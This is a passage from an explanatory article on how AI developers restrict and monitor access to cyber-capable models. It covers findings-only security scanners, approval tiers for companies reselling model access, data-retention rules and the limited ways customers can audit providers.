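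### Products that return only findings

A developer has less to monitor if users can't direct the model. Anthropic applied this idea in August when it began running Claude Security, its tool for checking code, on Mythos 5. An administrator at a company with an Enterprise plan switches the tool on, and a user selects a collection of code to scan. For each flaw the model finds, the tool reports the type of weakness, the model's confidence, the flaw's apparent severity and a suggested repair. The user can't ask Mythos for anything else. If she wants help applying the repair, she gets it from the models her company already has access to, and a person must approve every change.

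Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it. A user who can receive only a patch or an alert has far fewer ways to misuse it. In the screening example, an impostor would gain much less from this restricted tool than from full access, while a company that only wants its software repaired would gain nearly as much.

The remaining risk is that a suggested repair shows where the flaw is. Anthropic says the tool scans code that the customer owns, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source project. An attacker with an Enterprise account could perhaps scan a copy to find flaws, then use an open-weight model to exploit them. Limiting the output therefore makes flaws harder to exploit, but it makes them harder to find only if Anthropic can verify who owns the code.

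The tool suits a company that writes its own software and has developers to repair it but few security specialists. It does much less for the tester, who often has no access to the source code of the system she is attacking. The flaw may also lie in how two systems are connected. Even if she has the code, her client wants to know whether an intruder could use the flaw, and a severity rating doesn't prove that.

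Exploratory research is even harder to fit into a product like this. A researcher notices something odd, tests a guess about it, and chooses her next question based on the result. She may spend a week on behaviour that no existing category of weakness describes. A scanner's designer has to decide in advance what it will look for and report, so it is least useful for unexpected discoveries. Some researchers will therefore need to direct a model themselves, and developers will still have to vet and monitor them.

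### Selling the results to others

A company may also want to build one of these limited products, or use its vetted access on behalf of clients. The separate approval that Anthropic requires for this depends on how far the customer can influence the model:

- In a managed service, the customer receives only finished work. Anthropic accepts applications.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications only for its lowest tier, Defense Access, and requires data retention.
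- In an unconstrained product, customers can do more, such as prompting the model. Anthropic doesn't yet allow these.

An applicant describes how the offering works and what customers receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application, so Anthropic has someone to hold responsible. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the whole programme, so misunderstanding the rule could cause it to lose its internal access too.

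These approvals extend Mythos's abilities to people who have had no contact with Anthropic. A hospital can benefit from the model through a security company it already employs, without applying, buying security keys or training anyone to use it. But its data may pass through two companies, and it has to trust both. If the security company's product is a constrained one, zero retention isn't available.

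### How users can check the developer

Developers ask users for passports, certificates and records of their work. Users can verify much less about the developers.

Error rates would be the most useful evidence, but the figures developers publish, such as Anthropic's 85% reduction in biology fallbacks, concern blocked requests. They don't show how often monitoring flags approved users for permitted work or how often a reviewer clears them. Customers of the two newer systems could help supply this data because they see the full alerts. A group of banks could pool its results and publish the share of false alarms without revealing anyone's prompts.

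OpenAI and Anthropic give users some notice of rule changes. OpenAI promises to notify customers with zero retention in writing before it makes a model ineligible for that arrangement. Depending on its reason for the change, OpenAI may then store their text in encrypted form and normally exclude it from human review. If it is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Anthropic warned members of its programme in advance about the stricter login rules that begin on 15 December. Its 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June, the day it released Fable 5, but applied only to the new class of models, so nobody lost an existing arrangement.

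Outside checks are the weakest area. Anthropic's log of staff access would be useful to an auditor, but Anthropic holds it. Eligible organisations can also get access transparency logs, which should help them see when somebody has opened their data. Neither company appears to have published an independent audit of how its reviewers decide whether approved users have done something wrong. Attestation wouldn't replace such an audit, because it can identify the software but can't show whether a decision was fair.

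OpenAI says it hasn't trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opted in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. These promises address a common worry but not others that a security researcher might have, such as whether a flagged prompt could count against her when she applies for a higher tier.

Customers can test some of a provider's promises themselves. A bank that uses Anthropic's system could run a harmless exercise in which an employee uses her account as a thief might, and see whether an alert arrives. Promises to delete data are harder to test. The bank can confirm that its own copy of a prompt is gone, but it can't search Anthropic's computers for other copies.
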